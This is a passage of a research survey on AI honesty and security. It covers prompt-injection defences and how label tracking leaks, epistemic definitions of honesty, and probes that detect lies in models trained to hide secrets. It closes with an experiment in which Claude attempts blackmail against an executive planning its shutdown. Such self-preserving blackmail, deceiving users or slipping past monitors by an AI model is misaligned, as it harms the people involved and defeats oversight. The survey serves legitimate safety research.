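*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that uses two models. One writes code to carry out the user's request without seeing any untrusted data. The other reads untrusted data but cannot call tools. Each value carries a label recording where it came from and who may receive it, though such labels can fail to track what influenced a value.

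Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe a leak in this system. Their example amounts to the following code, where "balance" is private:

1. Set "rich" and "tmp" to true.
2. If the balance is above a threshold, set "tmp" to false.
3. If "tmp" is true, set "rich" to false.
4. If "rich" is true, send an email to the attacker.

If the balance is high, "tmp" becomes false and private. The program then skips the change to "rich", so "rich" stays true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, "rich" becomes false and no email goes out. The attacker therefore learns whether the balance is high.

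CaMeL adds a label only when an assignment happens, but here the leak comes from an assignment that happens only in the other run. As with the filmed dinner, we cannot establish secrecy from a single run. A system that labels data as it runs therefore needs rules that somebody has proved sound by comparing runs.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents with such rules. Its programs stop if a private value is about to affect whether a public conversation changes. Stopping can reveal one bit of information, which their guarantee permits. CaMeL restarts failed attempts using code that its label tracking doesn't cover, and Garby and colleagues explain how an attacker could use these restarts to extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

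They proved their guarantee in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The guarantee is a form of noninterference, a hyperproperty requiring that private inputs have no effect on public outputs. It covers any model and any agent written in the language without relabelling. When two starting situations look the same to an observer and the agent always finishes, she sees each possible output with the same probability in both. If the agent sometimes fails to finish, the distance between the two probability distributions is at most the average of its probabilities of not finishing in the two situations. For example, if those probabilities are 2 and 4 per cent, the distance is at most 3 per cent.

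Fides guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than full noninterference. Costa and colleagues give one definition in terms of an attacker's knowledge. Given the sequence of steps the agent took, the attacker must be unable to rule out any starting data that looked possible before the run. This definition ignores what the choice of steps reveals, so an attacker who sees which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may still learn something about the data. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive for their agent because it would essentially forbid public actions after the agent has read anything private.

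### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, with attacks planted in the data. Costa and colleagues report the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
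| Fides, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent without checks, and none succeeded against Fides with checks. Fides with checks completed an average of 50 per cent of tasks across the four groups. The basic agent averaged 42 per cent with checks and 84 per cent without them. A stronger model, o1, used the variables better and completed more tasks.

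Later systems also complete far fewer tasks when their security checks are on. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) has the model write a complete plan before any tool runs and keeps stored data out of later planning, so that an instruction hidden in Monday's invoice cannot change Tuesday's plan. Its label checks reduced task completion on AgentDojo from 53 to 29 per cent. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, it completed about 67 to 71 per cent without policy checks and 37.5 per cent with them. They also cite *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), where checks reduced completed Slack tasks from 15 to 8 out of 21.

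Garby and colleagues' own agent completed 65 to 75 per cent of the banking tasks with its checks always on, partly by letting the model's plan mark some untrusted data as trusted in advance. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on a task to make a payment by following instructions in a file. The attacker had replaced the instructions, and the plan had already approved the file as a source. Relabelling data this way weakens only the integrity guarantee, and their theorem on secrecy still holds.

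Much of the lost performance comes from guarding against untrusted data. Girrens and Wang attribute the drop in their results mainly to integrity checks. In Costa and colleagues' travel tasks, many tools had to satisfy only the confidentiality rule, and checks did not reduce the basic agent's score. Enforcing secrecy alone may therefore reduce performance much less than the reported drops, although none of these figures isolates its effect.

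### Why the guarantee does not cover honesty

Labels can also limit what the model learns. If Fides keeps a document in a variable that the main model never opens, the model learns nothing from the document's contents, though it might still guess them from its training. The guarantees cover what outsiders and the model can learn, but not whether the model answers honestly.

Suppose the user of the private-file agent asks, in the private conversation, whether the salary is above 60,000. The file lists it as 70,000, but the model answers "no". The model may have misread the file, or it may have the right figure and still answer falsely. Either way, the answer breaks none of the program's rules, and o still cannot rule out any salary.

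The proof applies to any model whose replies depend only on the conversation and independent random choices. This includes a model that always answers such questions honestly and one that never does, so we cannot use the proof to determine which of these models we have.

A planted instruction can exploit this gap too. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could tell the separate model to produce an empty summary. The main model would then send that summary to the right person, and every label check would pass. Girrens and Wang explicitly exclude alignment failures that arise independently of information flow. A formula stating that the model is honest would have to refer to what the model believes, but the secrecy proof refers only to the conversations the model receives and the replies it gives.

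## 2021 to 2026: writing AI honesty as a formula about knowledge

Computer scientists had already written an honesty formula for ordinary programs. In the 1990s they were designing standard languages in which programs from different makers could exchange messages, and the standards defined some messages by the sender's state of mind. A program should send "inform φ", for example, only if it believes φ. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, pointed out that nobody knew how to attribute beliefs of this kind to a program, so nobody could test whether it followed the standard. He replaced belief with K:

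i sends "inform φ" → K_i φ

In his model, a program's local state is its position in the code together with the values of its variables. His example program sets x to 5, adds 1 until x is greater than 6, and then sends "x > 6". The program obeys the formula because x is one of its own variables, so its local state always includes the value of x.

In *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (2006), Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues gave programs explicit beliefs instead. In their language, MABLE, every agent has a data structure listing its beliefs, which can be false. If agent 1 reads a global variable and agent 2 later changes it, agent 1 still believes the old value until it reads the variable again. A compiler translates the agents for a standard model checker, which can check claims about what they believe and what they send.

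Both methods work because somebody designed the variables or the list of beliefs. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh objected that the beliefs of agents from different makers "cannot be uniformly determined". His objection applies even more strongly to a language model, because nobody designed a place for its beliefs.

### Two rules for assertions

Suppose that agent i is a language model answering questions. There are two natural ways to require honesty, each of which should hold for every statement φ:

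- Knowledge rule: i asserts φ → K_i φ
- No-contradiction rule: i asserts ¬φ → ¬K_i φ

The knowledge rule is Wooldridge's formula. Since K_i φ can be true only if φ is, this rule forbids sincere mistakes as well as lies. It also forbids lucky guesses. The no-contradiction rule allows guesses, right or wrong, and forbids only assertions that contradict something the agent knows. That is closer to the ordinary idea of not lying, but it lets a system present guesses as fact when it doesn't know the answer.

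An agent i who says "I don't know whether φ" is also making an assertion, that she knows neither φ nor ¬φ. Under the definition of K, an agent who knows something also knows that she knows it. So an agent who gives this answer while knowing φ breaks both rules, but any agent can stay silent without breaking either.

### What a modeller would have to supply

To evaluate either rule, a model checker needs the same inputs as it does for the dinner:

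| Part of the model | Dining cryptographers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | who paid, and how each coin fell | anything a sentence can state |
| Observations | two coins and three announcements | the text of the conversation |
| Local state | all of these observations, and whether she paid | the conversation, the network's internal activations, or some part of them |
| Runs | 32, fixed by the protocol | every conversation, in every way the world could be |

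Basic facts in a protocol model are variables with definite values, and each message has a fixed meaning. Ordinary sentences can be vague, and a language model may write φ in a story or quotation without asserting it. So someone would have to decide which outputs assert which facts, much as analysts using BAN logic had to idealise messages.

The runs are even harder to specify. If every run takes place in the actual world, "Paris is the capital of France" is true at every moment, so by definition every agent knows it, including a network with random weights. In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses note that this happens even if an agent's local state never changes. To represent a model that doesn't know the capital, we need runs in which France has a different one. In those runs the training data would differ, and so would the model's weights, so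 the modeller has to say which weights go with which world. For a protocol, the program determines this automatically, but for a language model somebody would have to work out the results of training it on histories that never happened.

Some facts, such as 8,633 = 89 × 97, are true in every run, so every agent knows that 8,633 is not prime. A model that asserts "8,633 is prime" therefore breaks the no-contradiction rule, even if it only failed to find the factors. A model that names the right factors by luck still obeys the knowledge rule. Halpern and Moses acknowledge that this kind of knowledge ignores computing power, and that some applications need a definition that takes it into account.

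### Crediting an agent with too much

When verifying secrecy, a modeller who is unsure what the observer's local state contains can safely overestimate it, for example by assuming perfect recall. There is no equally cautious assumption for honesty.

Suppose two modellers choose different local states for agent i. One choice is finer, meaning that it separates every pair of moments that the coarser choice separates, and perhaps others. Like extra memory, a finer state can add to an agent's knowledge of the world but never reduce it. So for any φ about the world,

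K_i φ with the coarser state → K_i φ with the finer state

The effect of a wrong choice depends on where K appears in the requirement:

| Requirement that passes the check | If the modelled state is finer than the real one | If it is coarser than the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy: ¬K_o φ | the real system passes too | the real system may fail |
| Knowledge rule: i asserts φ → K_i φ | the real system may fail | the real system passes too |
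| No-contradiction rule: i asserts ¬φ → ¬K_i φ | the real system passes too | the real system may fail |

If the state is too fine, guesses count as knowledge, which makes the knowledge rule too easy to pass. Mistakes also count as contradictions, which causes false alarms under the no-contradiction rule. A state that is too coarse reverses both errors, so no single choice is safe for both rules.

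One apparent solution works only for a system that never makes a mistake. A system that obeys the knowledge rule under a coarse state makes only true assertions about the world, so it cannot contradict anything it knows about the world under a finer state. Even then, the solution doesn't cover the answer "I don't know", which can be true under the coarse state and false under the finer one.

A modeller could also check each rule with the state that is safe for it. If both checks passed, the result would be reliable, but the finest state would raise an alarm for every mistake the model could in principle have avoided, as with 8,633. Secrecy proofs can cause false alarms too, because an observer assumed to have unlimited computing power "knows" a private key that a real observer could not calculate. Protocol designers can remove the problem by adding more randomness, as with a one-time pad,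 but arithmetic cannot be changed to stop a language model's mistakes from looking like contradictions.

Errors can also come from the set of runs. If the modeller includes an impossible run in which the agent has the same local state but φ is false, the agent appears not to know φ. Modelling a two-headed coin as fair does this in the dinner example, and appears to prove an anonymity that doesn't exist. The same mistake can hide a lie, as with the AI model that reads a salary of 70,000 and denies that it is above 60,000. If the modeller allows for misprinted files when none can occur, there is a run in which the file shows 70,000 but the real salary is 50,000. The AI model then counts as not knowing that the salary is above 60,000, so its false answer obeys the no-contradiction rule.

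### A network that keeps one bit

A toy network receives two bits, x1 and x2, and stores only their exclusive-or, h. When somebody asks for x1, it answers "I don't know."

There are four possible inputs. If the local state is h, each value of h fits two of them, one with x1 = 0 and one with x1 = 1, so the network doesn't know x1 and its answer is true. If the local state includes the inputs, the network does know x1 and the same answer is false, although the network and its behaviour haven't changed.

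Now suppose that a different network also keeps only h but always answers "x1 is 0":

| Answer | Local state includes the inputs | Local state is h |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | breaks both rules | obeys both rules |
| "x1 is 0", when it is 0 | obeys both rules | breaks the knowledge rule |
| "x1 is 0", when it is 1 | breaks both rules | breaks only the knowledge rule |

The second network is guessing in both cases. If the local state includes the inputs, a correct guess counts as knowledge and a wrong one counts as a contradiction.

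Perfect recall is the right assumption about an eavesdropper, but here it would put the inputs in the local state, and the network would count as lying about a bit it no longer has. If the local state were h alone, a network would not count as lying even if someone had trained it to discard whatever it might have to disclose. The choice depends on whether we want to know what the network received or what it kept.

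For a real language model, this distinction may disappear. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), by Nikolaou and colleagues, proves that, under certain conditions, different prompts always produce different hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes as it reads. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets these conditions, so its final hidden states fit only one input text, although working out which one takes a lot of computation. So, unlike with the toy network, we get the same K whether we use all these hidden states or the prompt as GPT-2's local state.

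The hidden states therefore don't provide a more modest account of what the model knows, because a fact can be present in the state without the network being able to use it, just as an agent can hold a ciphertext it cannot open. We need the part of the state that the network does use, which researchers look for with probes. Even if a probe finds that part, testing whether the probe's output is equivalent to K_i φ would still require the full set of runs, as in the anonymous broadcast.

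### Honesty as a best guess

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023) defines honesty and deception without K, for agents in a causal model. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) restates the definition of deception. Agent S deceives agent T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about φ, and S does not believe φ. In one example, S has a weak army but defends its position as if the army were strong, so that T will not attack. T then falsely believes that S is strong.

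These definitions refer only to behaviour, including how an agent would behave if circumstances changed. They avoid the problem of choosing a local state inside the network, but applying them requires knowing what the system would do in untested situations.

That difficulty is central to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out in 2021. The aim is to train an AI system to report what it knows, including things its developers cannot check. A fact is latent for someone who cannot observe it directly. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state this problem mathematically. They describe the world as a graph of variables in which arrows represent causes, and they distinguish the true model of the world from the agent's own model.

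Suppose somebody asks the agent for the value of a variable Y, and the agent has observed o. Its answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if y is the agent's best guess, meaning that for every other possible value y′,

Pr_A(Y = y given o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ given o)

where Pr_A is probability according to the agent's own model. An agent that gives sunshine a probability of 0.34, and rain and fog 0.33 each, is honest if it answers "sunny", although it thinks this answer is probably wrong. The definition applies to agents that state a single value. Friedl and colleagues say that it would have to change if the question asked for probabilities.

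Their example of a football referee shows how far this is from K. The referee relies on what the linesmen report, so that report is his local state:

| Case | Truthful | Honest | Knowledge rule | No-contradiction rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time. They correctly report offside, and he calls offside. | yes | yes | broken | obeyed |
| The same linesmen wrongly report offside, and he calls offside. | no | yes | broken | obeyed |
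| The linesmen are always right and report onside. He thinks somebody has bribed them, and calls offside. | no | yes | broken | broken |

In the last case, the report settles whether the player was onside in every possible run, so by definition the referee knows that the player was onside. But the definition of K assumes that the referee knows which runs are possible. Because he is wrong about that, the definition doesn't distinguish his sincere false belief from a lie.

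### Training an agent that imitates its evaluator

Developers cannot directly reward an agent for saying what it believes, because they cannot see its beliefs. They can reward true answers and hope that honesty follows. Friedl and colleagues prove that this hope is justified when the agent's observations determine the answer and the agent is capable enough, because its honest answers are then exactly the true ones.

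The observations settle the answer when one value has probability 1 given them, which is close to saying that K_i (Y = y) is true for some y. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that any agent doing well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an accurate model of how the environment works. Once the model is accurate enough, it assigns the true value more than half the probability, so that value is the agent's best guess.

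But the feedback must come from an evaluator, who may be unable to check every answer. In another of their examples, an agent learns to say whether a piece of code is correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. If the engineer makes mistakes during training that the agent can predict, every agent capable enough to earn the most reward learns to give the engineer's verdict, even when it believes something else.

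The main theorem concerns an engineer who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof takes four steps:

1. In training, telling the truth and predicting the engineer's verdict earn the same reward, because the engineer is always right.
2. An agent whose goal is to match the engineer is therefore as good as possible in training.
3. If the training method does not favour any of the equally capable agents over the others, it may produce this one.
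4. When the agent later sees code with a bug that the engineer would miss, it answers "correct", although it believes that the code is faulty.

An agent with a different goal looks the same to the developers, just as a run with a different payer looked the same to cryptographer 0. The developers therefore cannot know that their agent is honest, however many training answers they check.

The theorem shows only that training may produce the imitator, not that it is likely to. The argument depends mainly on step 3. A training method could prefer the honest agent for another reason, such as honesty being simpler to learn, even if both agents behave identically in training. According to the abstract, no strategy based only on behaviour and feedback produces an honest agent with certainty, but the theorem supports this only for strategies that, as far as the developers know, might return either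 agent. Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal state, could provide further feedback.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers share the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. This is true for a protocol because everyone reads the same specification. For a language model, it presupposes an answer to what the model's internal states represent. They acknowledge that without this assumption it may be hard even to define an honest answer, since the agent's model may contain nothing that corresponds to the question. The imitator theorem is still informative because it shows that training can fail even when the assumption holds. The theorem that honest answers coincide with truthful ones is harder to apply because it depends on the variables being shared.

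### Machine-checked proofs about a supervisor

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) argues that nobody can verify a language model's honesty from its text alone. Unlike most papers on AI honesty, the preprint includes proofs in Lean and specifications in TLA+, a language for writing system descriptions that a model checker can check, so it looks like the closest counterpart to the protocol work.

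Under their definition, an honest model must give a correct answer with probability at least 1 − ε when a question has an answer in the actual world, and must decline to answer with probability at least 1 − ε when it has none. This requires much more than honesty, because a model fails if it truthfully says "I don't know" to a question that has an answer.

The first theorem concerns a model whose response depends only on the question. Suppose somebody asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study found. The model has to give the study's conclusion in a world where the study exists and decline in a world where it doesn't, each with probability at least 1 − ε. The model's probabilities of giving the conclusion and of declining are the same in both worlds because the question is the same. These two probabilities would have to add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 if ε is below 0.5, so no such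 model exists for those values of ε.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on keeping the model fixed while the world changes. If the study existed, it might have been in the training data, in which case the weights would be different. A pair of runs with the same weights in both worlds may therefore include a run that could not happen, which makes the model look more ignorant than it is. The theorem also doesn't involve a supervisor. Even if a supervisor could see the model's internal calculations for this question, those calculations would be identical in both worlds, so the theorem doesn't show that the obstacle is seeing only text.

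The second theorem allows the model to look up documents and adds a supervisor who can do only a limited amount of checking. If checking a fabricated answer would exceed that limit in both worlds, the supervisor sees the same thing in both and gives the same reward. Mason and Anand conclude that no learning algorithm can teach the model to give the answer in one world and decline in the other.

The Lean proof covers less than this. It assumes that the supervisor's observations are the same in both worlds and that the training update depends only on those observations, then derives in two lines that the update is the same in both worlds. The argument is weakest in the remaining steps, which the preprint says are informal. A model that reads different documents in the two worlds can respond differently even after identical updates, because it could have learned when to decline from other questions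 whose answers the supervisor had the resources to check.

In the TLA+ specifications, too, most of the apparent results follow directly from the definitions. One specification divides answers into truths, plausible lies and obvious lies, and defines a judge who accepts everything except obvious lies. The model checker finds a plausible lie that the judge accepts. The other specification labels each answer's source and coherence, and its judge accepts only answers with the right labels, which no plausible lie has by construction. Mason and Anand acknowledge this, calling the results conditional and saying that the substantive question is whether the definitions describe real systems.

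The clearest difference from the dinner is that Mason and Anand's proofs assume that the supervisor cannot distinguish the two cases. For the dinner, the model checker used the coins, the announcements and a list of what cryptographer 0 could see to derive that she could not distinguish two payers.

Their experiments also show that this premise doesn't describe typical answers. They asked four models how confident they were and scored how well the replies separated correct answers from fabrications. The models scored between 0.28 and 0.36, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. This means they tended to report more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers, so a supervisor who trusted confident answers less would score between 0.64 and 0.72 using only text. These results don't refute the theorem, which needs only one fabrication that the supervisor cannot detect,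 but they show that text carries useful information.

Internal measurements helped somewhat more. One score was based on entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. It reached 0.757 on 800 answers to questions that either had a known answer or had none. When the supervisor could check 30 per cent of answers, choosing them by entropy raised accuracy from 75.8 to 90.2 per cent, compared with 87.6 per cent when choosing by length. But entropy reflects how decisively the model writes, not whether it knows the answer. It was misleading for citations, because models invented them more fluently than they recalled real ones.

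### What an imperfect model can still support

A defender of formal methods could reply that protocol proofs are conditional too. Chaum's proof applies only if everyone announces correctly, and proofs in Dolev-Yao models apply only if nobody can break the encryption. Halpern and Moses argue that there is no single correct way to attribute knowledge and that the right choice depends on the application. So a proof about a language model might be useful even if the local state it assigns to the model is only an approximation, as long as the approximation is stated as a condition.

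The reply works best for systems with a part that somebody designed. Halpern and Moses mention a definition under which a computer knows φ only if φ appears in a designated part of its storage. If a language model had to answer from a database, we could check whether its answers ever contradict the database, as MABLE checks messages against a list of beliefs. The result would depend on the database containing what the model relies on, and it would not cover answers that came from the weights.

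If we are confident about only a small part of what the network itself keeps and uses, our local state for it is too coarse, and a pass under the no-contradiction rule proves little. A failure is more conclusive, because if the small part already settles φ, so does any larger state that includes it, and the network has contradicted something it knows.

In the toy network, for example, if h is 1 and the network answers "x1 and x2 are equal", it breaks the no-contradiction rule whether its local state is h or includes the inputs, so we don't have to decide between them. A violation found with too many runs included also stands, since extra runs can only reduce what the network appears to know. Leaving out a real run can make the network appear to know φ when it doesn't, because φ might be false in the missing run.

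An imperfect model can therefore provide better evidence of dishonesty than of honesty. Even then, the evidence shows only that the network had the information and contradicted it, which a sincere speaker can also do, as the referee did when he distrusted his linesmen. The condition is also harder to check than those in protocol proofs. Cryptographers can inspect a coin or choose a longer key, but "the network uses this part of its state to represent φ" is a claim about the system under test, and only experiments on the network can support it.

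## 2022 to 2026: experiments on reading a language model's internal state

A modeller can copy each agent's local state from a protocol's specification, but researchers have to look for the corresponding variable in a language model by experiment. The model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and then recomputes the list in a series of steps called layers. A linear probe takes the activations h from one layer and computes a weighted sum w · h, using weights w chosen during training. It then gives one of two answers, depending on whether the sum is above or below a threshold.

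In the anonymous broadcast, a variable v could replace a knowledge test only if v was equivalent to K_i φ in every run. A probe's output is a candidate for v. Researchers test the probe on a sample of inputs, using their own labels, and both the sample and the labels have caused errors.

### Probes for truth

In 2022 Burns and colleagues trained probes to find truth without labels for which sentences were true. They relied instead on the rule that a probe that gives a sentence probability p should give its negation 1 − p. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object that too many other properties pass this test, such as whether most Westerners believe the sentence or whether it would be true in some other possible world.

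Training probes on labelled sentences did not solve the problem. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used sentences marked true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and reported high accuracy, but their datasets contained no negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added some in 2023, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even if the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. A probe that detected only whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together would fail this way, because it would also classify "Paris is not the capital of France" as true.

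Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to give wrong answers when the context contains a marker. In those contexts the right answer differs from the model's output, so researchers can check which of the two a probe predicts.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. K meets three of them by definition:

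| Standard | What it requires | Does K_i φ meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. | Yes, because K_i φ implies φ. |
| Coherence | It respects logic and does not change when we rephrase a sentence. | Yes, because an agent knows everything that follows from her information. |
| Uniformity | We can decode it in the same way whatever the subject. | Yes, because the definition is the same for every φ. |
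| Use | It helps to determine what the model does. | Not necessarily. |

Accuracy is hard to test because we need questions with settled answers. We cannot use "humans have free will" or a forecast about the economy, although we would most like to know what a model believes about such questions. On settled questions, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

K_i φ can hold even when agent i cannot use φ, as when she holds a ciphertext she cannot open. A probe could therefore match K_i φ perfectly and still be little help in judging whether the model is honest. But a probe that finds something the model does use may not match K_i φ, because the model can use a false belief and K_i φ requires φ to be true.

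### A probe for strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe, which other researchers call the Apollo probe, to detect deception instead of truth. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes how to rebuild it using the activations of Llama 3.3 70B after layer 22. The probe is trained on true statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. Its threshold is set using its scores on 1,000 ordinary answers, and it is tested on role-playing scenarios.

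The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers while raising a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by using the method in the original code, which appears to differ from the one the original paper describes. The original paper describes averaging the scores of the tokens in each answer, then choosing a threshold that 1 per cent of ordinary answers exceed. The code pooled the tokens from all the answers and chose a threshold that 1 per cent of tokens exceed. With the method the original paper describes, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive answers.

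Even with that figure, most of the probe's alarms would be false if lies were rare. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, then among 100,000 answers the probe would flag about 73 of the 100 lies and about 999 of the 99,900 honest answers, so only about 7 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools under pressure, shows that a single summary score can mislead. Its probe for falsified statements has an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen transcript with falsification above one without 97.9 per cent of the time. But at a threshold that gives false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe catches only 56.8 per cent of the transcripts with falsification. When the false alarm rate is lowered to 1 per cent, it catches 18.9 per cent.

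The *AgentDecept* probe also reads the activations of a different model from the one that produced the transcripts. Gemini produced them, and the researchers replayed them through GLM-4.7-Flash. The probe may help find suspicious transcripts, but it cannot show Gemini's local state.

### Liars whose beliefs researchers have checked

Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green may therefore not be lying, because it may have come to believe the claim or learned the answer as a reflex. The researchers surveyed seven families of models trained in earlier studies to deceive or hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly contradicting.

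Checking what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that some method already exposes. Cooney and colleagues used models' written reasoning to expose the lies. They trained 13 models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, that reason openly about a secret and then deny it in their answers. One of these models treats every user as female. When a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, it reasons that the user is female and writes "allée", the feminine form. When the user asks whether it knows their gender, it reasons that it does, but answers that it has no information about this.

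Written reasoning may not reflect what the network computes, so they also tested the models on tasks unlike those in training. The models with a secret about gender acted on it in 60 per cent of cases when based on Qwen 3.5 and in 78 per cent when based on Qwen 3.6. Some tasks did not require the secret, so even a model that fully believed it would score below 100 per cent.

Three of the detectors they tested did not read the reasoning. The Apollo probe reads activations during the answer. The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it has just lied, and reads the activations at its "yes" or "no". The third detector asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours "yes". The table compares lies that a prompt told the models to tell with lies that came from training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of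 honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still tended to score trained lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75). But the threshold, which came from ordinary answers, no longer separated the two groups, so the probe's classifications were almost useless.

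Cooney and colleagues then used a prompt to give the secret about gender to a Qwen model that had not been trained to lie. The Apollo probe again scored 0.5, so it could not detect this kind of lie even without that training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training the models to lie had weakened it.

A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro reading both the reasoning and the answer, did better, scoring 0.82 on the trained liars. But to verify the models' beliefs, Cooney and colleagues had removed any response in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, which gave this detector an advantage. They conclude that current detectors may help with a broader audit but cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

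Other benchmarks point to the same difficulty. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail on new types of lie, particularly when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie, which is when we most need to read the internal state. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes and reports failures when models play characters who contradict the facts. The right verdict in these cases is unclear, since a model speaking for a character may not be asserting anything.

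### Asking a second model to read the activations

A linear probe answers one fixed question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. The oracle receives a question with placeholder tokens in it. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the target model to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length:

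h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of the words before or after an activation. They did this for four models: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5.

The hardest tests used models that had since been trained further to keep secrets. One model played Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading internal states. Another model followed instructions in an encoded part of its prompt while refusing to reveal them. The oracle was right about these 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the earlier method. The oracle was not trained on activations from either model, so these results show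 transfer to a new setting.

An oracle cannot yet serve as v because its error rates are far too high. Karvonen and colleagues report that it often guesses wrong and has not been trained to signal uncertainty.

Even a correct answer may not show what the target model worked out. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle might reconstruct the text the target model was reading and answer from that text instead. This is a serious possibility because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts lead to different hidden states.

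Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule it out by training models on invented biographies and then giving them prompts that contained only a person's name, which did not reveal facts such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the three open models answered about 14 per cent of questions about these people correctly, compared with about 5 per cent without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. Some of the information must therefore have come from what the models had learned, though most answers were wrong.

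### Changing the state to see what the model does

Finding information in the activations does not show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can change the activations and see whether the output changes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models, using a tool called the Jacobian lens.

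For each layer, they measured how a small change in an activation h affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's last step gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, across many contexts. Each word also has its own direction in the space of activations, and an activation typically contains no more than about 25 of these directions to any meaningful degree.

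In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" scored highly in the lens. The researchers swapped the amounts of "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the activations, changing nothing else, and the model answered "Rugby". In a larger test over many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

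They then checked whether these directions matter more than the rest of the activation. They took the activations the model produced when asked about each concept and split them into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from affecting the lens directions in later layers, the success rate for swapping the remainder fell to zero.

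This is the strongest evidence in these experiments for the standard of use, at least for what a model reports. Another experiment tested behaviour with a scenario in which the model finds material it could use to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. While the model reads the scenario, the lens shows words such as "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, and the share of trials in which it described the scenario as a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, although it still refused in most of the altered trials.

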